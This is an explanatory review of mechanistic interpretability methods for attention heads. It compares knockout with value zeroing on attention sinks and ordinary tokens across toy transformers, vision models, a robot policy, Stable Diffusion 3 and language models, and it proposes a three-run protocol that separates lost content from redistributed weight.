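A head could in principle add nothing by spreading its attention so that ordinary values cancel out. Fesser and colleagues prove that this cannot be what happens once one token holds almost all the weight. If the sink holds at least 1 − ε of the weight, the head's output is no longer than δ, and no value vector is longer than V, then

length of the sink's value ≤ (δ + ε·V) / (1 − ε)

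With ε = 0.01, V = 8 and an output of exactly zero, the sink's value vector can have a norm of at most 0.08, because the other tokens have too little weight to cancel a larger one.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that attention weight has to concentrate on one token in a similar task, where a head must output the average of the earlier vectors at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. If the head puts noticeable weight on ordinary tokens at a position where it should output zero, those tokens must have values close to zero. But the head also uses those values to compute the average at the trigger, so they can't all be close to zero. As the error shrinks, a one-layer model must therefore put nearly all of its weight on the first token at every non-trigger position. The result for several layers is weaker and guarantees a sink only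 in at least one layer and at some position.

The proof that the sink is necessary depends on the attention weights summing to one. Ran-Milo also considers ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and does not normalise the row. A head of this kind can solve the task exactly with no weight on the first token. Without normalisation, blocking one key would leave the other weights unchanged, so knockout and value zeroing would be equivalent for a single query.

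An earlier experiment with text-like data fits this account. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) trained a one-layer model on sequences of characters. Three characters, "t", "e" and the space, acted as triggers, and the character after a trigger repeated the one before it. After any other character, the next one followed fixed probabilities. The head attended to the preceding character at the triggers and elsewhere to the first token, whose value vector was close to zero. When they removed the attention layer's output, predictions at the triggers became worse than random guesses, while the other predictions were unaffected. Replacing softmax with ReLU attention during training also removed the sink here.

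### A token whose content every position needs

The broadcast task uses a two-layer transformer with one head and one MLP per layer. The input is again 32 random vectors of 64 numbers. The source is whichever vector points furthest in a fixed direction, so its position changes from one example to the next. The model has to multiply the source vector by a fixed rotation matrix and add the result, the payload, to every position:

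target at position i = vector i + rotated source vector

The model cannot determine the payload from position i's own vector, so it has to find the source and move its content to position i through attention. In the trained model, the average attention weight on the source was 92.90% in layer 1 and 96.68% in layer 2. These weights alone would suggest that both layers deliver the payload.

Fesser and colleagues intervened on one layer at a time and ran the rest of the model as usual. The table shows the resulting error against the original target.

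| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0481 | 0.0481 |
| Value zeroing of the source | 4.3652 | 3.0729 |
| Knockout of the source | 0.5886 | 2.2692 |
| Source value from another example | 0.1021 | 1.9489 |
| Ordinary value from another example | 0.2554 | 2.0133 |
| Value zeroing of an ordinary token | 0.0547 | 0.0487 |

Knockout and value zeroing both show that the source matters in both layers, and zeroing an ordinary token's value confirms that the damage depends on which value is zeroed. But layer 1 appears more important under value zeroing, while layer 2 appears more important under knockout, which causes almost four times as much error there as in layer 1.

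A model that left out the payload and returned every input vector unchanged would have an error of about 1.05, the average square of the numbers in the payload. Value zeroing produced errors three to four times that large, so it must have done more than remove the payload. The knockout in layer 2 must have done more too, since the missing payload could account for less than half of its error of 2.2692. The rest could come from the other tokens' values, because blocking a source that holds 96.68% of a row's weight multiplies every other weight in the row by about 30.

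### Which layer carries the payload

To find out what the source's value contained, Fesser and colleagues replaced it with the source value from an unrelated sequence, the donor, and kept all the attention weights in that layer. If the value carries the payload, the model should add the donor's payload to the original vectors, so they compared the output with that sum. Before the swap, the output missed this donor target by 1.914.

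In layer 2, the swap reduced that error to 0.230. The output changed almost identically at every position, and the direction of the change closely matched the difference between the two payloads (cosine similarity 0.944). Swapping in an ordinary token's value from the donor changed the output by about as much, but moved it further from the donor target, to 2.123. The payload therefore came from the content of the source's value, not just from the large weight on that position.

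The swap in layer 1 transferred almost nothing. The error against the donor target fell only from 1.914 to 1.868, and the cosine similarity was 0.162. Later parts of the model could have cancelled information that layer 1 delivered, but the simpler explanation is that layer 2 carries this information and layer 1 does something else the model needs.

Knockout ranked the layers correctly here, but there is no reason to expect it always will. In the do-nothing task, it had a large effect at a token with no content. The donor swap is better evidence because it tests a specific prediction about the new output, whereas either cut can only show that the output got worse.

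### Why zeroing did so much damage in layer 1

The swaps also help explain the error of 4.3652. Zeroing the source's value in layer 1 raised the error by 4.32. Replacing it with an ordinary token's value from another sequence raised the error by only 0.21, and replacing it with another sequence's source value raised it by 0.05. Using a normal value vector instead of zero therefore removes about 95% of the damage, even when the vector has the wrong content.

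One explanation is that the values in layer 1 share a component that the rest of the model relies on. Donor values and knockout preserve it, while value zeroing removes it. This would also explain the reversed ranking. Replacing the source's value with the layer's average value would test this directly, but Fesser and colleagues do not report that test for the broadcast task.

Zeroing may also have put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that several common interventions produce internal vectors unlike the natural ones. The difference is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can also activate pathways that are normally inactive. A change in layer 1 has plenty of opportunity to do this because it passes through an MLP and the whole second layer.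 Fesser and colleagues caution that zeroing can destroy other information that later layers use, and they treat both cuts only as tests of whether the model needs the sink.

### How much a toy task can establish

The do-nothing task refutes both the rule that a model does not use a connection if value zeroing has no effect and the rule that a large knockout effect means content passed through. Layer 1 of the broadcast model shows that a large effect from value zeroing does not identify where the payload travels. These conclusions hold however artificial the models are, because one counterexample is enough to refute a general rule. The tasks cannot show how often such cases occur in models that people use.

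The numbers are also less general than the arithmetic behind them. Their error bars cover the choice of test sequences but not the variation between training runs, which can matter a lot. In another two-layer model that Fesser and colleagues trained on the broadcast task, layer 1 was the broadcast layer, and in layer 2 each position mostly attended to itself. In a third, both layers gave the source only about 69% of their attention, and the error was 0.3093 before any intervention. Fesser and colleagues also helped the do-nothing model by supplying a token that it could use as a sink without hurting its performance.

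Results on purpose-built models can depend on how the models were trained, even when they are real language models. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026) used seven techniques to train 61 small language models to show unusual behaviours. How easily interpretability methods could detect a behaviour depended strongly on the training objective, the behaviour, the architecture and how the researchers generated the data. The study did not involve attention cuts, but it gives a reason not to treat effect sizes from one toy model as typical.

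A problem that appears in a toy model does not automatically disappear in a large one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), which found many incompatible explanations for the same tiny networks, argues that anyone who expects such problems to disappear at scale has to show why. There is direct evidence that both kinds of attention sink exist outside toy tasks. Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama 2 7B that is active on computer code but attends mainly to the first token on Wikipedia text. *Attention Sinks* describes sinks in language models that tag a series of tokens with a common direction, which resembles broadcast. Fesser and colleagues also identified both kinds in pretrained vision models.

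*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) also reports a null result from value zeroing in two language models, where zeroing the first token's value in every head caused only a negligible drop in performance. Zeroing it only in the heads with strong sinks worked as well or slightly better. As in the do-nothing task, this shows that the models can do without the first token's content, but they may still need somewhere to put the attention weight.

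## What happened when both cuts were made in large trained models

Few studies have applied knockout and value zeroing to the same tokens in a large trained model. These studies used image-recognition models, a robot controller and an image generator, and mostly tested attention sinks. The closest evidence for ordinary tokens in language models comes from an experiment that removed many tokens at once.

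### Sinks in vision transformers

After the toy tasks, Fesser and colleagues looked for the same two kinds of sink in pretrained vision transformers. These models divide a picture into square patches, treat each patch as a token, and add a token called CLS that gathers information about the whole picture. In the first three models the researchers examined, CLS was the main sink in the early layers and patches were the main sinks in the deeper ones. Only certain heads had sinks. In DINOv2-L, some heads had one for nearly 80% of pictures, while neighbouring heads never did.

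The researchers sorted the sinks by how long the sink's value vector was compared with the other values, and by whether the head added roughly the same vector, at different strengths, to every position. In DINOv2-G, one cluster of sinks had values less than a fifth of the usual length, like the sink in the do-nothing task. In a second cluster, the sinks had values of ordinary length and the heads added a shared vector to every position, as in the broadcast task.

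They then edited sinks of both kinds and measured how much the patch vectors in the final layer changed:

| Intervention on the sink | Low-value sinks | Ordinary-value sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | Little change | Large change |
| Sink value from another picture | Little change | Fairly small change |
| The head's average sink value | Little change | Fairly small change |
| Value of an ordinary token | Large change | Large change |
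| Knockout | Large change | Large change |

Fesser and colleagues plot the sizes of these changes but describe them only in words, so the results show which changes are larger but not how many times larger.

For low-value sinks, the two cuts lead to opposite conclusions about whether the connection matters, as they did in the toy model. For ordinary-value sinks, both cuts show that it matters. But the heads tested seem to add much the same vector from these sinks whatever the picture shows, since a sink value from a different picture worked almost as well as the original. In the toy broadcast task, by contrast, the sink's value in the second layer carried content specific to each input.

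### The first token in a robot policy

*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* tests π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It plans 50 actions at a time, starting from random noise and refining the whole plan in ten steps. A robot in a simulated kitchen carries out the first five actions before the model plans again. Each planned action has its own token. These action tokens attend to one another and to a prefix containing a start marker, the images and the instruction. The start marker is the sink with the short value vector described in the section on calculating the difference.

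The researchers edited the marker and compared each planned sequence with an unedited one that started from the same observation and noise. They also ran 250 episodes for each edit, 50 on each of five tasks such as closing a fridge or opening a drawer.

| Edit to the start marker | Median change in planned actions | Successful episodes out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 107 |
| Value zeroing | 0.238 | 140 |
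| Knockout | 0.036 | 116 |
| Marker's value from another observation or task | 0.003 | 107 |

For scale, when the unedited model makes two plans from the same observation but different noise, they differ by about 0.33. Value zeroing therefore changed the actions about 70% as much as new noise would, and knockout about 11% as much. Knockout caused the smaller change for all 15 starting states tested.

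This is the reverse of the result for low-value sinks in vision transformers, where zeroing was almost harmless and knockout was disruptive. A short value vector and a large attention weight therefore aren't enough to predict which cut will affect a model's output more.

The replacement result helps explain why zeroing had an effect. The marker's value is almost the same for every observation, so swapping in the value from another observation changes very little. The researchers describe it as an approximately shared bias, a constant that the rest of the model has learned to depend on. Zeroing removes this constant, so the large effect of zeroing is not evidence that the marker carries information about the scene.

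Value zeroing raised the success rate by 13.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 7.0 to 19.4. Knockout raised it by 3.6 points, with an interval of −1.5 to 8.7, which includes no effect. Both intervals compare a cut with the unedited model, so they don't directly test whether the two cuts differ. Value zeroing succeeded in 24 more episodes than knockout, a difference of 9.6 points. Treating the two sets of episodes as independent samples gives an interval of about 1 to 18 points, so the difference is probably real but could be small.

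The gain from zeroing also varied between experiments. In a second run on the same tasks, zeroing raised successes from 114 to 129, a gain of 6.0 points, and halving the marker's value gave 128. On five reversed tasks, such as opening the fridge instead of closing it, zeroing raised successes from 99 to 118. Neither follow-up included a knockout. In the first run, closing the fridge accounted for 14 of the 33 extra successes.

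Some variation is unavoidable because the simulation does not repeat exactly. Graphics processors can add up attention values in a different order each time, and the resulting tiny differences in the robot's actions can change how it touches an object. Two runs of the same policy have different outcomes in 7 to 11% of episodes. When the researchers replaced the marker's value, 17 episodes changed from success to failure and another 17 from failure to success.

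Oddly, removing part of the model's normal computation made the robot more successful, and the researchers did not establish why. The unedited model's actions depended on the marker's value, but the model did better on these tasks without it, so a cut can have a large effect without harming performance.

### A larger change in the layer and a smaller one in the action

The researchers also measured the size of the change each cut makes inside the attention layer. Using untouched runs, they calculated the vector that value zeroing removes, *p*·*v*, and the change that knockout makes, *p*·(*m* − *v*), including the matrix that combines the heads and the scaling this model applies to the result. Averaged over queries, layers and refinement steps, the change had a length of 2.96 for value zeroing and 5.67 for knockout.

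For numerical stability, the calculation leaves out queries for which the marker held more than 99.99% of the attention in any head. This excluded only 2.8% of queries overall but about half of those in layer 1, where the marker receives the most attention. Knockout changes the output far more than zeroing does for these queries, so leaving them out probably makes the gap between the two cuts look smaller than it is.

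In general, knockout's mild effect on the actions can't be explained by the freed weight rebuilding what the marker had contributed. If it had, *p*·*m* would have been close to *p*·*v* once the model had combined the heads, and the change from knockout would have been close to zero. The change was nearly twice the change from zeroing.

The rest of the model must therefore respond much less to the change from knockout. Dividing the average change in the actions by the average change in the layer gives 0.238/2.96, or 0.080, for value zeroing and 0.051/5.67, or 0.009, for knockout. By this rough measure, a change of the same length affected the actions about nine times as much when it came from zeroing.

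The direction of the change may explain this, although the researchers did not test whether it does. Zeroing removes a similar vector from the action tokens on every observation, so its effects could build up over 18 layers and ten refinement steps. The change from knockout depends on what else each query attends to, so parts of it could cancel out. Zeroing also increased the spread among the 50 planned actions to 1.38 times its usual size, while knockout left it at 0.99 times.

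These results are consistent with the formulas for a single layer, which can still identify connections where the two cuts will do different things. Finding out which cut changes the output more requires a full run of the model. This is true despite the good correlations in *WISH* and in the work by Hwang and colleagues, because both compared knockouts with other knockouts.

### Two tokens on which the cuts agreed

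*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* found that the first and last of the 50 action tokens bear little resemblance to sinks, although earlier work on this kind of robot policy had described them as sinks too. Together, the two tokens receive 5.4% of the attention that goes to action tokens, compared with 4.0% under an even split, and their value vectors are of ordinary length.

The researchers edited both end tokens in every layer. The unedited model succeeded in 113 of 250 episodes, compared with 121 after knockout and 120 after value zeroing. Neither gain (3.2 and 2.8 percentage points) is distinguishable from zero, and a direct comparison of the two cuts found no detectable difference. This agreement is unsurprising because the end tokens have little attention weight to redistribute.

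Success rate is sensitive enough to detect the effects of these cuts, so a crude measure does not explain why the two agree. When the researchers replaced the values of the third and fourth action tokens with values from another observation, success fell by 28.4 points. A similar loss from cutting the end tokens would have been obvious.

The two cuts had similar effects on success, but zeroing changed the robot's actions about twice as much as knockout did. On fixed observations, zeroing the end tokens' values changed the five actions that the robot carries out by 0.021 on average, and knockout changed them by 0.011. The size of the change is a poor guide to success, since the replacement that lowered success by 28.4 points changed the same five actions by only 0.006.

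The third and fourth action tokens would have been a better test of the two cuts, because they are ordinary tokens that the policy clearly depends on. But the researchers only replaced these tokens' values and did not try zeroing or knockout on them.

### Image generators

Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, studied Stable Diffusion 3, which generates images from written prompts. The model starts with noise and removes it in 20 steps, and at each step the text tokens and image tokens share the same attention rows. For every head and step, they identified the token that received the most attention on average. In layer 12, where attention was most concentrated, that token received about 9.5% of it. Almost all of these tokens were text tokens.

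Wu and Summa's main experiment used only knockout, on 553 prompts. They blocked the top token in layer 12 and measured how well the picture still matched the prompt using CLIP-T, a score computed with the help of another model. The average score changed by −0.0005 (95% interval −0.0017 to 0.0007). They had decided in advance to treat changes below 0.002 as negligible, so on this measure the knockout made no practical difference.

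Wu and Summa tested value edits in a smaller experiment with 32 prompts, replacing the value with zeros, an average value, or a mixture of the average and the original. They also ran knockouts of varying strength. Every interval included zero for both kinds of edit, and they conclude that neither kind affects the match between picture and prompt.

This is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears. The smaller experiment seems to have targeted the first token in the sequence rather than the token with the most attention. Wu and Summa say it reduced attention 44,000-fold, which is the figure from their check on the first token, and that token received the most attention less than 0.2% of the time. The sample is also too small to rule out a meaningful effect. The interval for a full knockout ran from −0.0034 to 0.0025, past their threshold of 0.002 in both directions.

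Knockout did change the pictures themselves. Wu and Summa compared each new picture with the original using LPIPS, a measure of visual difference that is zero for identical pictures. In the main experiment the average was 0.189. To find out whether blocking any token would do the same, they ran a control on 64 prompts, blocking either the top tokens or the same number of randomly chosen tokens in every head of layer 12:

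| Tokens blocked | Top tokens | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.347 | 0.053 |
| 5 | 0.436 | 0.104 |

Blocking the top token changed the picture more than six times as much as blocking a random one. The example pictures still showed the prompt's subject, but their layout, viewpoint and style often changed.

The control matches the number of tokens but not their attention weight. The sequence has more than 4,200 tokens, so an even share is less than 0.024%, while the top token in a head holds about 9.5% on average. Blocking a random token therefore usually removes much less content and frees much less weight. The control shows that the top token matters more than a typical one, but not whether the cause is lost content or redistribution. Measuring LPIPS after value zeroing the same token would help distinguish the two, but Wu and Summa report no such measurement.

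CLIP-T is also a poor measure for comparing the cuts. When Wu and Summa blocked the top 50 tokens in a test with 64 prompts, CLIP-T showed no detectable change. HPS-v2, a score that predicts human preferences, fell by 0.020 more when they blocked those tokens than when they blocked 50 random ones. CLIP-T seems to measure very little beyond whether the right subject is in the picture.

Agreement on such a measure supports the narrow claim that neither cut stops the model from drawing what the prompt describes, which is what Wu and Summa set out to test. The agreement doesn't show that the cuts have similar effects on the picture. It would be evidence of that only if the measure responded clearly to some other intervention on the same model, as the robot's success rate did.

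### Ordinary tokens in language models

The largest comparison on ordinary tokens comes from Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*. They wanted to know how many tokens a language model needs to attend to. For every query in every head and layer, they ranked the tokens by attention weight, kept the top few and removed the rest. They then looked for the smallest number of tokens they could keep with the model's prediction loss still within 5% of normal.

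The researchers removed tokens in two ways. In the main version, they left the kept tokens' weights unchanged, as in value zeroing. In the other, they renormalised those weights, as in a knockout.

| Model | Tokens needed, weights unchanged | Tokens needed, weights renormalised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 226 | 7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33 | 15 |
| Mistral-7B | 14 | 8 |

In Gemma-7B, knocking out all but each head's top seven tokens raises the loss by no more than 5%. Zeroing the values of the same tokens raises it by more than that, and the researchers had to restore more than 200 of them to bring it back within the limit. The tokens ranked from 8th to 226th therefore seem hardly to matter as a group under knockout, yet the model depends on them under zeroing. Both results are possible if the removed tokens have much the same average value as the kept ones, like the redundant token in the earlier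 example.

A few heads may account for much of Gemma-7B's result. Limiting only its first layer to 128 tokens per query, with the weights unchanged, raised the loss by 70.9%. Limiting a single head in that layer raised it by 62.1% on a smaller set of documents. Gemma-2-9B, a later model in the same family, needed only 12 tokens with unchanged weights, so Gemma-7B's extreme figure isn't typical even of closely related models.

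Mudarisov and colleagues repeated the comparison with a 10% limit and with a ranking that also took the length of the value vectors into account, making 12 comparisons in all across the three models. Renormalising reduced the number of tokens needed in ten of them, made no difference in one and increased it in one, from 9 to 11 for Mistral-7B.

The choice of cut also affected whether Gemma-7B and Qwen appeared to need to attend to many more tokens as the text grew. The researchers gave the models questions that depend on a single fact and added up to about 4,000 tokens of irrelevant text. With unchanged weights, the number of tokens needed to keep answers close to normal rose from 64 to 760 for Gemma-7B and from 32 to 64 for Qwen. With renormalised weights, it stayed at 32 for Gemma-7B and 16 for Qwen.

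Mudarisov and colleagues evaluated the two versions in the main comparison separately and could not confirm that they had used identical passages and settings. A mismatch is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 226 against 7, but it could matter for 9 against 11.

The experiment also removes a large group of tokens everywhere in the model at once, so it does not show the effect of cutting one connection. Its advantage is that it always keeps the tokens that receive the most attention, so it mostly removes ordinary tokens, which the studies of sinks leave out.

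### How often the two cuts lead to different conclusions

The table lists the comparisons by the tokens the researchers targeted:

| Target | Measure | Value zeroing | Knockout | Same conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-value sinks, vision transformers | Final patch vectors | Little change | Large change | No |
| Ordinary-value sinks, vision transformers | Final patch vectors | Large change | Large change | Yes |
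| Start marker, robot policy | Planned actions | 0.238 | 0.036 | No |
| End tokens, robot policy | Success | +2.8 points | +3.2 points | Yes |
| Probably the first token, image generator | CLIP-T | None detected | None detected | Yes, but on an insensitive measure |
| All but the top seven tokens, Gemma-7B | Prediction loss | Rises by more than 5% | Rises by at most 5% | No |

The two cuts led to the same conclusion in three cases and different conclusions in three. This shouldn't be read as a 50% rate, because the studies chose most of their targets for being unusual, and one of the agreements is on a measure that barely responds to anything. The table does show that the choice of cut can change the conclusion in large trained models, and that neither cut always has the larger effect.

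None of these studies reports a rank correlation between the two cuts or how often they disagree on single, ordinary connections. None reports a clear sign reversal in a model's output, although the arithmetic for a single head allows one. The closest case is the spread of the robot's planned actions, which rose 38% after value zeroing and fell 1% after knockout.

Even for sinks, any rate of disagreement between the cuts would depend on the architecture. Fesser and colleagues trained their own vision transformers and counted sinks across 368 heads per picture. The standard model averaged 0.25 sinks per picture with low values and 0.09 with values of ordinary length. A version with gating, which lets the model turn down a head's output directly, had no low-value sinks and averaged 3.80 with values of ordinary length. If both kinds of sink respond to the cuts as they did in the pretrained models,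 the cuts would disagree about most sinks in the standard model and agree about nearly all of them in the gated one.

The rate at which the two cuts agree on ordinary connections would also depend on how large an effect must be to count. Most tokens receive very little attention from any one query, so both cuts will usually have almost no effect. The cuts would therefore agree on most randomly sampled connections, but this would be weak evidence of how often they agree on the connections researchers care about. A more useful sample would include only connections where at least one cut has a clear effect.

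It would take little computation to count how often the two cuts should have opposite immediate effects on a word's score at a head. The estimate in *WISH* already has separate parts for lost content and redistribution, so the count would only require comparing the lost-content part with the total. The robot results suggest that this count might not hold for the final output, so a researcher would still need to run both cuts in full on some of the same connections.

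## Separating lost content from redistributed weight

A knockout's effect could come from lost content or from redistributed weight. Value zeroing isolates the effect of lost content, and a third run can isolate the effect of redistributed weight. Comparing all three runs helps to show what caused the knockout's effect.

### The three-run protocol

The researcher first runs the model untouched and saves the attention weights, the value vectors and the outcome. The next three runs use the same prompt, query positions, target keys, heads and layers:

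1. Value zeroing: keep every weight and remove the target's contribution, *p*·*v*.
2. Knockout: set the target's attention score to minus infinity, which removes its contribution and multiplies the other weights by 1/(1 − *p*).
3. Redistribution only: keep the target's contribution and multiply the other weights by 1/(1 − *p*).

The table applies this to key 1 of the three-key head, whose keys contribute 1, 4 and 2 to the answer token's score per unit of attention weight.

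| Run | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.1 | |
| Value zeroing | 0.5, value empty | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.6 | −0.5 |
| Knockout | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3.2 | +1.1 |
| Redistribution only | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3.7 | +1.6 |

The changes from value zeroing and redistribution add up to the change from knockout: −0.5 + 1.6 = +1.1. This holds in any head, because the change is −*p*·*v* for value zeroing, *p*·*m* for redistribution, and the sum of the two for knockout.

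The redistribution run doesn't require any change to the attention code. The researcher can add *p*·*m* to the head's output at the query, calculated as

*p*·*m* = *p* / (1 − *p*) · (output − *p*·*v*)

This run follows from the algebra, but no published study seems to have used it. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* comes closest, calculating the same vector from unmodified runs but never passing it on its own through the rest of the model. The redistribution part of the estimate in *WISH* takes little compute and can serve as a preview before the full runs.

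The redistribution run also has a weakness, because its weights sum to 1 + *p*, which never happens in normal use. The head's output can be unusually long if *p* is large and the target has an ordinary value vector. A researcher can add half of *p*·*m* and check whether the effect roughly halves. If it doesn't, the full-strength run may have pushed the model into an abnormal state.

The protocol is also useful when a knockout has no effect. For the redundant token in the section on calculating the difference, value zeroing changes the total by −1.2 and redistribution changes it by +1.2, so they cancel in the knockout. The saved vectors can be used to predict when such cancellation is likely. Mudarisov and colleagues derive formulas for the error each kind of cut causes, and these imply that knockout changes a head's output less than value zeroing does whenever *v* is closer to *m* than to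 zero.

### Why the final outputs may not add up

After the head, each change passes through MLPs, normalisation and later attention layers. These are nonlinear, so the effects on the model's final output don't have to add up. The shortfall or excess is the interaction:

interaction = knockout effect − value zeroing effect − redistribution effect

Suppose value zeroing changes the answer's final token score by −0.4, redistribution changes it by +0.3, and knockout changes it by −0.3. The separate effects sum to −0.1, so the interaction is −0.2. Removing the content lowers the score by 0.4 under the original weights but by 0.6 once the other weights have grown, since the score then falls from 0.3 above its original value to 0.3 below it. Describing a fixed percentage of the knockout effect as lost content would therefore be misleading. The researcher should report all three effects and the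 interaction.

*Abstention and Noise Filtering* (Wang, 2026) presents results this way for a different pair of changes. Wang trained language models with a null option in the softmax, with a gate that scales down individual values, with both, and with neither. In models with 124 million parameters, the null option lowered the prediction loss by 0.0052, one type of gate by 0.0091, and the two together by 0.0106. The table lists the separate gains and their overlap of 0.0037. Wang also compares models that share a random seed before averaging. The equivalent here is to calculate the interaction for each prompt, then report the average with an interval showing how much the interaction varies.

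The outcome has to be a signed quantity, and the gap between the answer's score and its main competitor's score works well. A distance doesn't work because changes of length 3 and 4 can combine into a change of any length from 1 to 7. Distances can still limit how large the effect of redistribution could be. In the robot experiment, value zeroing of the start marker changed the planned actions by 0.238 on average, and knockout changed them by 0.051. If the effects of lost content and redistribution on the actions were additive, redistribution alone would have to change the actions by between 0.187 and 0.289 and cancel most of the effect of zeroing. A change outside that range would prove an interaction.

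Cutting several layers at once adds another source of interaction. Starting with one layer is easier, and because the changes at the heads must add up exactly in that case, it provides a check on the code before more layers are cut. Repeating all the runs with the later attention weights frozen would then show how much of the interaction comes from changes in those weights.

### Other controls

Changing where the freed weight goes can rule out particular explanations for a knockout's effect.

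| Control | Where the freed weight goes | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect to a sink or null token | An almost empty token | The knockout amplified ordinary tokens |
| Replace the value with a mean or donor | It stays on the target | Zero was itself a disruptive value |
| Restore the split between groups | Other tokens in the target's group | Weight moved from one group to another |

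To redirect the weight, the researcher sets the target's weight to zero after the softmax and adds the removed weight, *p*, to the sink's weight. The row still sums to one, and no ordinary token gains weight. If the knockout's effect persists, amplified content from ordinary tokens can't be the whole explanation. If the sink's value vector is zero, the head's output is the same as under value zeroing.

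In the Penzai software library, *KnockOutAttentionHeads* redirects all attention in the chosen heads to the start token, immediately after the softmax. According to the documentation, this assumes that attending to the start token is a reasonable default, and it may work less well for heads that never do so. The same caution applies to redirecting a single key's weight.

Restoring the split of attention between groups is useful when a prompt has natural parts, such as an image and a question. Suppose image tokens hold 0.20 of a row, including 0.05 on the target, while a text sink holds 0.60 and other text holds 0.20. An ordinary knockout leaves the image with 0.158 and raises the text sink to 0.632 and the other text to 0.211. To restore the split, the researcher rescales each group to its original total, so the remaining image tokens share 0.20, the text sink returns to 0.60, and the other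 text returns to 0.20. The drawback is that the weight on each remaining image token grows by a third instead of about 5%.

In *Approximating Softmax in Pretrained LLMs*, Zhu, Hu and Kozlowski (2026) used this control while looking for versions of the softmax that need less computation. They made the attention in ten language models either flatter or sharper, matched the average size of the two distortions, and compared the damage. To test whether the damage came from weight moving between strong and weak keys, they took the smallest set of keys that held 90% of each row's weight. They then rescaled the weights in this set and those on the remaining keys to their original totals, keeping the distorted proportions within each group.

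At the larger distortion size, the restoration changed the gap between flattening and sharpening in all ten models but didn't always remove it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, flattening did more harm before the restoration, but sharpening did slightly more afterwards. Both the movement of weight between the groups and the proportions within them evidently mattered.

In a different test, *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* fixed each query's total weight on the robot model's 50 action tokens and changed only how that weight was distributed among them. Distributing it equally cut the number of successful episodes from 58 to 6 out of 150. Distributing it according to the distance between the query and each key, using averages from other tasks, produced 64 successes. Because the totals stayed the same, the drop must have come from the arrangement of weight among the action tokens.

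None of these controls shows whether blocking the same amount of attention weight elsewhere would do similar damage. Testing that requires knocking out random tokens that together receive as much weight as the target.

### Redirecting attention in vision-language models

Where the freed weight went made a measurable difference in experiments by Zhang and colleagues. They edited the keys of visual sinks, which sent attention back to the text sink. Earlier researchers had regarded the attention on visual sinks as misplaced and moved it to the rest of the image. Zhang and colleagues also tried this redistribution instead of editing the keys. In every layer, while the model read the prompt, they spread the sinks' attention over the other image tokens in proportion to the weights those tokens already had. They applied one version to all heads and another only to heads that put more than half of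 their attention on the image.

Attention to the object in the question rose to as much as 2.6 times its original level in Qwen3-VL-8B and doubled or tripled in InternVL3.5-8B, but neither model answered more accurately.

| Measure | Key edit | Redistribution over the image |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Qwen3-VL-8B | 73% before and after | Flat |
| Accuracy, InternVL3.5-8B | 71% before, 68% after | Flat |
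| Answers that stayed the same | 99% and 94% | 89 to 97% |
| Shift in output probabilities (KL divergence) | 0.004 and 0.001 | 0.01 to 0.09 |

Redistributing the blocked weight changed the models' outputs more than the key edit did, most clearly in the probabilities. Judging by accuracy alone, it would have seemed to make no difference where the weight went.

The sinks' values explain why the key edit had so little effect. In models like these two, a visual sink's value vector was less than a tenth as long as a typical image token's and pointed in much the same direction as the text sink's. The key edit therefore moved attention between two tokens with similar, near-zero value vectors. Spreading that attention over the image instead gave more weight to ordinary content.

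The same edit failed on Gemma-4, where most layers let a token attend only to a limited stretch of preceding text. In those layers the question can't attend to the text sink, and the image sinks have values of ordinary size that supply most of the attention output. The key edit barely reduced their attention but changed the output considerably in one model, with a KL divergence of 0.53. Before redirecting weight to a sink, a researcher therefore has to check that the query can attend to it and that its value is small.

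### Attention without a shared sum

The redistribution problem comes from the softmax, and some models use something else. In sigmoid attention, the head converts each score to a weight separately:

weight of key j = 1 / (1 + exp(−score j))

*Underscoring the Problem* (Sood, Singh and Bansal, 2026) points out that sigmoid and ReLU attention remove the coupling between keys. For a single query, knockout and value zeroing are therefore the same intervention, and the redistribution run adds no information.

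A model can drop the rule that weights sum to one and still couple its keys. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, replace the softmax with

weight of key j = max(exp(score j) − 1, 0) / sum over all keys of |exp(score) − 1|

A key with a negative score gets zero weight but still adds to the denominator, so zeroing its value has no effect, while removing the key raises every other nonzero weight. The target key's weight, *p*, therefore no longer determines how much the other weights grow.

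Minus infinity is also the wrong score for a knockout here. A score of 0 removes the key, because exp(0) − 1 is 0. In the three-key head, exp(score) − 1 is 4, 2 and 1, which gives weights of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. Removing key 1 should leave the others with 0.67 and 0.33. If the code applies the formula to a score of minus infinity, key 1 still adds |0 − 1| = 1 to the sum, and the others get 0.50 and 0.25.

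Zuhri and colleagues trained softpick models with 340 million and 1.8 billion parameters and found no heads with a first-token sink in either. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 0.3 of its attention on average. By that measure, 63% of heads had a sink in the smaller softmax model and 15% in the larger one. But the larger softpick model did worse than its softmax counterpart on every benchmark they ran. Sood and colleagues found that 29 of 238 heads were dead in a softpick model with 230 million parameters. Value zeroing will show no effect in a head that outputs nothing, whatever the target.

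### A null option in the softmax

Other models keep the softmax and add an option to attend to nothing. OpenAI's gpt-oss models give each head a learned score *b* for an extra key that no token occupies and whose value is always zero:

weight of key j = exp(score j) / (exp(*b*) + exp(score 1) + … + exp(score n))

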